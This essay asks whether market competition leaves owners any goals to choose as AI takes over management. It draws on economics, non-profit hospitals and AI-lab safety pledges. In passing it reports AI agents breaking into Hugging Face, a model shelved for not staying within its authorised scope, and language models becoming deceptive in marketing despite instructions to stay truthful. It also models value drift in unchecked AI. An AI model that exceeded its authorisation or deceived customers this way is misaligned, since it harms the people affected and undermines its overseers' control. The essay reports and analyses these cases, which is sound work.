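Chess players once expected a lasting division of labour between people and machines. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0. A month later they played a match in which both could consult a computer, and drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. People hoped that players could now concentrate on strategy.

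A tournament in 2005 seemed to confirm this. Teams could include any mixture of people and computers, and two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at guiding the machines and combining their advice. Writers on the economy took this as a model for work in general, expecting a person with a machine to beat either one alone.

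The advantage shrank as chess programs improved. Grandmasters can now rarely improve on a program's choice by overruling it. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, most top-level games end in draws. A patient player may still add a little by choosing which lines the program should study more deeply.

Machines turned out not to need people for chess strategy either. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, it won 28 and drew the rest. Grandmasters admired its long-term sacrifices, which seemed to show judgement they had thought of as human. If business strategy develops in the same way, people working alongside AI may be only a stage, and a firm that insists on having a person choose its markets will eventually be at a disadvantage.

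This should happen more slowly in business than in chess. AlphaZero could play millions of games, each with a clear result, while Corrie can try supermarkets perhaps once in ten years. The rules of business also change while companies compete.

In chess, the rules fix the goal and both players accept it before the first move, so the game offers no evidence about whether competition forces people to hand goal-setting to AI. Two sisters playing each other for fun would have no reason to let a program choose their moves, even though it could choose better ones.

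## Whether competition leaves owners any goals to choose

Many people think markets force companies to pursue profit, whatever else their owners want, because a firm with any other goal earns less than its rivals and eventually closes. If so, it hardly matters whether people or AI set a company's goals, because either would have to choose profit.

### Survival without a motive

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed how a market could enforce profit as a goal even if no owner held it. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Firms likewise survive if they make a profit and fail if they lose money, whatever their owners intended.

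Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, although no employer changed anything. The same could happen with AI. If companies that let AI set their targets were more profitable, they would gradually make up more of the economy, even if every other owner kept refusing to delegate.

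In Alchian's argument, firms only have to do better than their actual competitors. He compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success," he wrote. Economists often draw a stronger conclusion from his argument. A profile of Alchian on Econlib says that the companies that survive are those whose managers came close to maximising profit, and Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as letting economists treat firms as if they were profit maximisers.

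An owner's freedom therefore depends on how good her rivals are. Suppose Corrie makes a million lamps a year at £12 each and could make them abroad for £10.50.

| Price of a lamp | Yearly profit in the town | Yearly profit abroad |
|---|---|---|
| £14 | £2 million | £3.5 million |
| £13 | £1 million | £2.5 million |
| £12 | £0 | £1.5 million |
| £11 | −£1 million | £0.5 million |

At £14, the sisters can afford the £1.5 million a year it costs to keep the factory in the town. At £11, they can keep it there only until their savings run out. Their goal is the same in every row, but whether they can act on it depends on competition.

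### A lake that everyone pollutes

*Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), is the best-known account of competition destroying what the competitors value. Alexander took the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that everyone hates but keeps going.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999. Others see this and switch theirs off too. Once 400 have done so, they earn $600 each and the farmers who still filter earn $300.

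Once 700 farms have switched off their filters, those still filtering earn nothing. If one more farm does the same, they lose money, while the polluters still make nearly $300 a month. By Alchian's rule, farmers who filter on principle go out of business first, and those who remain all behave as if they never cared about the lake.

In this example all thousand farmers would be better off under a rule that forced everyone to filter, so none of them has to give up a goal to escape the trap. They lack only a way to enforce an agreement. Alexander, writing before AI could do much office work, thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain such traps, and that technology would weaken all three restraints. His prediction about coordination is the most doubtful, since technology also makes it easier to check whether a neighbour's filter is running.

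### The rule of none

In a May 2026 lecture, *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli made the related argument that owners can use a factory to employ people only while investors expect it to make a profit. The sisters own Corrie's building and machines, but if nobody will lend to a lamp maker that stays in an expensive town, they may be unable to replace the machines when they wear out. If Corrie has to earn £1 million a year to satisfy its lenders, the lowest price at which the factory can stay rises from £12 to £13.

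Cordelli argued that nobody decides where investment goes, even though investment determines which industries grow and how a society develops. No single investor controls it. Investors have no procedure for reaching a joint decision, and their interests conflict, since climate policies that hurt one investor raise the value of another's wind farms. If investors must cut labour costs to survive, the market constrains them as much as it does the workers they dismiss.

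She called the result alienation and argued that it can't be domination, because it isn't the product of any person's will. To show what is wrong with it, she imagined a trustworthy, transparent computer that responds to reasons and makes the decisions that transform people's lives. Even if the computer chose well, people couldn't see their lives as their own doing or as an expression of priorities they could revise. Her remedy is popular control of investment, including a planning agency and public banks.

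If Cordelli is right, an AI that took over the direction of the economy would replace a market that nobody was directing. That should reduce the alarm about AI a little, though her computer example implies that people would have something to regain in either case. Her claim about investors applies only if they have no reasonable alternative in the long run, and economists have partly measured how often that is true.

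### How much room companies have

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they wouldn't if markets quickly removed every firm that fell short of the best. Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 review of the research that, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same labour, materials and equipment as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the gap was more than five to one. The differences also tended to last from year to year.

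Some of this gap is measurement error, because many studies count revenue instead of physical output, so a firm that can charge high prices looks productive. The rest shows that weak firms can last for years. It also suggests that owners of strong firms could give up a good deal of profit without closing. A plant at the 10th percentile, though, may have no room for any goal except survival.

Stronger competition reduces the slack. Ready-mixed concrete is too heavy to carry far, so its makers compete locally, and Syverson found that the least productive plants were missing in areas where customers had more suppliers. James Schmitz found a similar effect in North American iron ore mines, which faced cheap Brazilian ore in the early 1980s. The mines' output per hour had hardly grown for years, then roughly doubled within a decade, mostly because they changed their work practices. Some of the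 old practices had protected jobs, so the miners lost something they valued when the slack was removed.

AI could have a similar effect if every company can rent the same excellent manager. Gaps that come from poor management would shrink, so rivals' inefficiency would no longer protect the sisters. Differences in brands, patents and locations would remain.

Managers also seem to use the discretion they have. In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between large American companies. Wherever they worked, some bought other companies, while others cut costs or borrowed little. Differences between managers helped explain investment, borrowing and profits even after accounting for differences between the companies. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce later studied companies whose chief executives left for reasons such as death or illness,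 and found no unusually large changes in policy afterwards. Boards may therefore choose managers because their styles suit changes the boards already want. Either way, managers or boards had a choice, although it was mostly about strategy and might have served the same goal of profit.

### Hospitals that aren't supposed to make a profit

Non-profit hospitals are a better test of objectives, because they have no shareholders and their charters commit them to goals other than profit. In the early 1990s California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Mark Duggan found that private non-profit hospitals responded to the payments as strongly as for-profit ones. Both drew poor patients with insurance, but not those without it, away from public hospitals. The non-profit hospitals put most of the money into their financial reserves.

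In a second paper, from 2002, Duggan found that non-profit hospitals in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more to the payments than those in areas with few. Differences in their finances didn't explain this, and he concluded that non-profit hospitals imitate the for-profit ones they compete with.

This is the strongest evidence here that competition can replace an organisation's goal while its charter stays the same. It comes from one state and one subsidy, though, and a hospital might seek profit to fund care that loses money. Jill Horwitz found in 2005 that American for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and public hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, such as psychiatric emergency care. Non-profit hospitals were often in between. Their goal still had some effect, and their exemption from most taxes helps pay for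 it.

### AI companies that promise to slow down

Several closely competing AI companies say they have aims besides profit. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

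Under this rule Anthropic pauses only when it has a significant lead, just as the sisters stay in the town only while lamps sell for enough. In a close race no company has such a lead, so if all of them adopted the rule, none would pause, even if every one of them wanted to. But the change doesn't prove that Anthropic gave up its goal. It could have changed its objective and kept the same final end, because someone who cares only about safety might also drop the pledge if a pause by one company merely let a less careful rival go ahead.

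Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. He unilaterally committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but coordinating on speed requires other companies to take part.

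OpenAI gave up more that month when, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had released a new model a week earlier, and Google announced one two days later. A company with as little choice as the last fish farmer with a filter couldn't have held the model back.

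However, the delay may also have been good for profit. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September a US senator was investigating. Few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The decision shows that a leading company can afford to delay one product, at least for a while, but not how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety if customers and regulators didn't care.

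### Spending the profits somewhere else

Ryan Greenblatt's reply to David Krueger, that the question is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits", also answers arguments of this kind. The sisters could let Corrie maximise profit, as every surviving rival does, and spend the dividends on their real goals. Customers don't know or care what the owners do with the money. Competition may therefore determine the objective of the business without determining its owners' final goals.

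Milton Friedman had made a similar case for shareholders in 1970. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied that the separation works only if shareholders can undo the harm a company does as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. For example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings and owns part of a shop that sells high-capacity ammunition magazines could give her dividends to a gun-control campaign, but it would probably be more effective if the shop stopped selling the magazines.

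Corrie would save £1.5 million a year by moving abroad, or £7,500 for each of its 200 jobs. If the sisters could create an equally good job in the town for £5,000 a year, they should move the factory, spend £1 million a year replacing the jobs and keep the other £500,000. If each job would cost £10,000 a year, the dividends wouldn't cover replacing them all, and the sisters would do better to keep the factory where it is, as long as lamp prices allow it. So Greenblatt's reply works well for a goal such as a secure income, which money can buy from anyone, and less well for a goal that depends on how the company earns its money.

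Hart and Zingales also described how shareholders can lose a goal that most of them share, which they called amoral drift. Suppose 10,000 people each own 100 shares in Corrie, and each would pay £1,000 to keep the factory in the town. A buyer who plans to move it offers £1 a share more than the market price. Each shareholder gains £100 by selling, and her decision almost never determines whether the bid succeeds, so she sells. Together they gain £1 million and lose something worth £10 million to them. Hart and Zingales proposed letting shareholders vote directly on such policies. The sisters don't need such a vote, because each one's decision affects the outcome.

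### Rivals that want only to grow

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, doubted that owners would keep even their final goals in the very long run. Like Christiano, he thinks human values could still direct the work after human labour becomes hopelessly uncompetitive, but he worries that some values may compete better than others.

Carlsmith faulted Alexander's essay for mixing two problems. Better coordination would rescue the essay's fish farmers, but it fails against a rival who wants what the others regard as waste. He called such rivals "locusts," which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle other galaxies, a locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy, even to make paper clips, would refuse to burn it and might fall behind.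 The paper-clip maker would sign a treaty against burning galaxies, but the locust would have no reason to.

Here the strategy-stealing assumption fails because of what people want, even if AI obeys them perfectly. Carlsmith lists other such cases, in which a competitor may gain by being willing to lie, by not caring whether its successors share its values, or by not considering whether its strategy causes suffering.

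A small experiment gives some idea of how many sales a company might lose by staying honest. In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose 14%, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The customers were also language models, and they couldn't return a product or warn their friends, so an honest company could lose far fewer sales in a real market.

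Owners who spend their profits can also compete with rivals who reinvest everything, because they can borrow. If a new assembly line would earn more than a loan costs, a bank will lend the money, so Corrie can be as efficient as any rival while the sisters spend every dividend on the town. The sisters will end up less wealthy than owners who reinvest, but that matters only in a bidding contest or a fight.

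Carlsmith was unsure how bad a world of locusts would be, because locusts intelligent enough to build spaceships might also be conscious. But he thought it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad, and that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint. He found that restraint frightening too, because an authority strong enough to prevent locust-like values from arising might become tyrannical or stop the world from learning anything new.

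### Whether values ever escape selection

In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, hoped to let their machines compete while the two of them worked out what they wanted. That plan works only if the machines' values stay fixed while almost everything else about them changes. Those values may not stay fixed because, as Krueger argued, it takes a lot of resources to get good evidence that a system does what its owner wants, and a less careful rival can do without that evidence.

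Suppose two owners start with equal resources. The careful owner checks that each new generation of AI still serves her goals. The checks work, but each one reduces her resources by 2% relative to her rival's. The careless owner doesn't check, and in each generation a tenth of the resources still serving his goals shifts to other goals. After 50 generations, the careful owner has 27% of all the resources, about 0.4% still serves the careless owner's original goals, and the remaining 73% serves goals that neither of them chose.

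In this example, competition rewards the careless owner's successors but not the owner himself, who ends up worse off by his own standards than the careful owner does. She keeps her goals but controls less of the world with every generation, which is another form of the continual disadvantage of keeping control.

The loss disappears if machines can copy a goal exactly and prove with little effort that they have done so. Software may well be better at this than parents are at passing on their values. But the societies that have tried hardest to control what their members believe haven't generally been the most powerful, so fixing values firmly may have drawbacks beyond the effort of checking. A single government or AI could also end the competition, although its own departments might still compete for influence.

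### What spending freely requires

Owners can keep choosing their final goals, however intense the competition for profit, if their property is secure, they have more than they need to survive, and no rival can seize the surplus.

David Duvenaud, who worked on the disempowerment paper, questioned whether property rights would last in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He imagined a small group of people who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but who neither produce anything nor decide how it runs. It wasn't clear to him why their ownership would continue to hold. He admitted this was one of the vaguer parts of his argument and that people might well keep collecting a small rent forever. For now, owners can rely on courts and police, which people still run.

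The surplus could also shrink. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, in which most goods get much cheaper. The danger comes when growth has used up a basic resource, such as land or energy, and people have to bid for it against machines. If the sisters' needs cost 1% of their income, and that cost grows 10 percentage points a year faster than their income (at continuous rates), their needs would take all their income after 46 years. The sisters would still own their shares and could choose any goal, but they would have nothing left to spend on it. Duvenaud added that others might come to think it decadent for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Owners who hold land or energy directly, instead of buying it each year, would be safer, provided they could keep it.

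Whether they can keep it depends partly on how expensive defence is. Suppose an attacker as rich as the sisters spends half his wealth on weapons. If they need 20p to counter each pound he spends, defence takes a tenth of their wealth and they can spend the rest as they like. If they need £1, it takes half. If they need £2, it takes everything, and their only remaining goal is to avoid being conquered. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave a roughly 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about such things. Lamp companies don't need to arm themselves, because a court will stop a rival who tries to take Corrie's factory by force. States have no court strong enough to protect them, so a government that spends its surplus on its citizens has to be sure that its neighbours can't seize the surplus.
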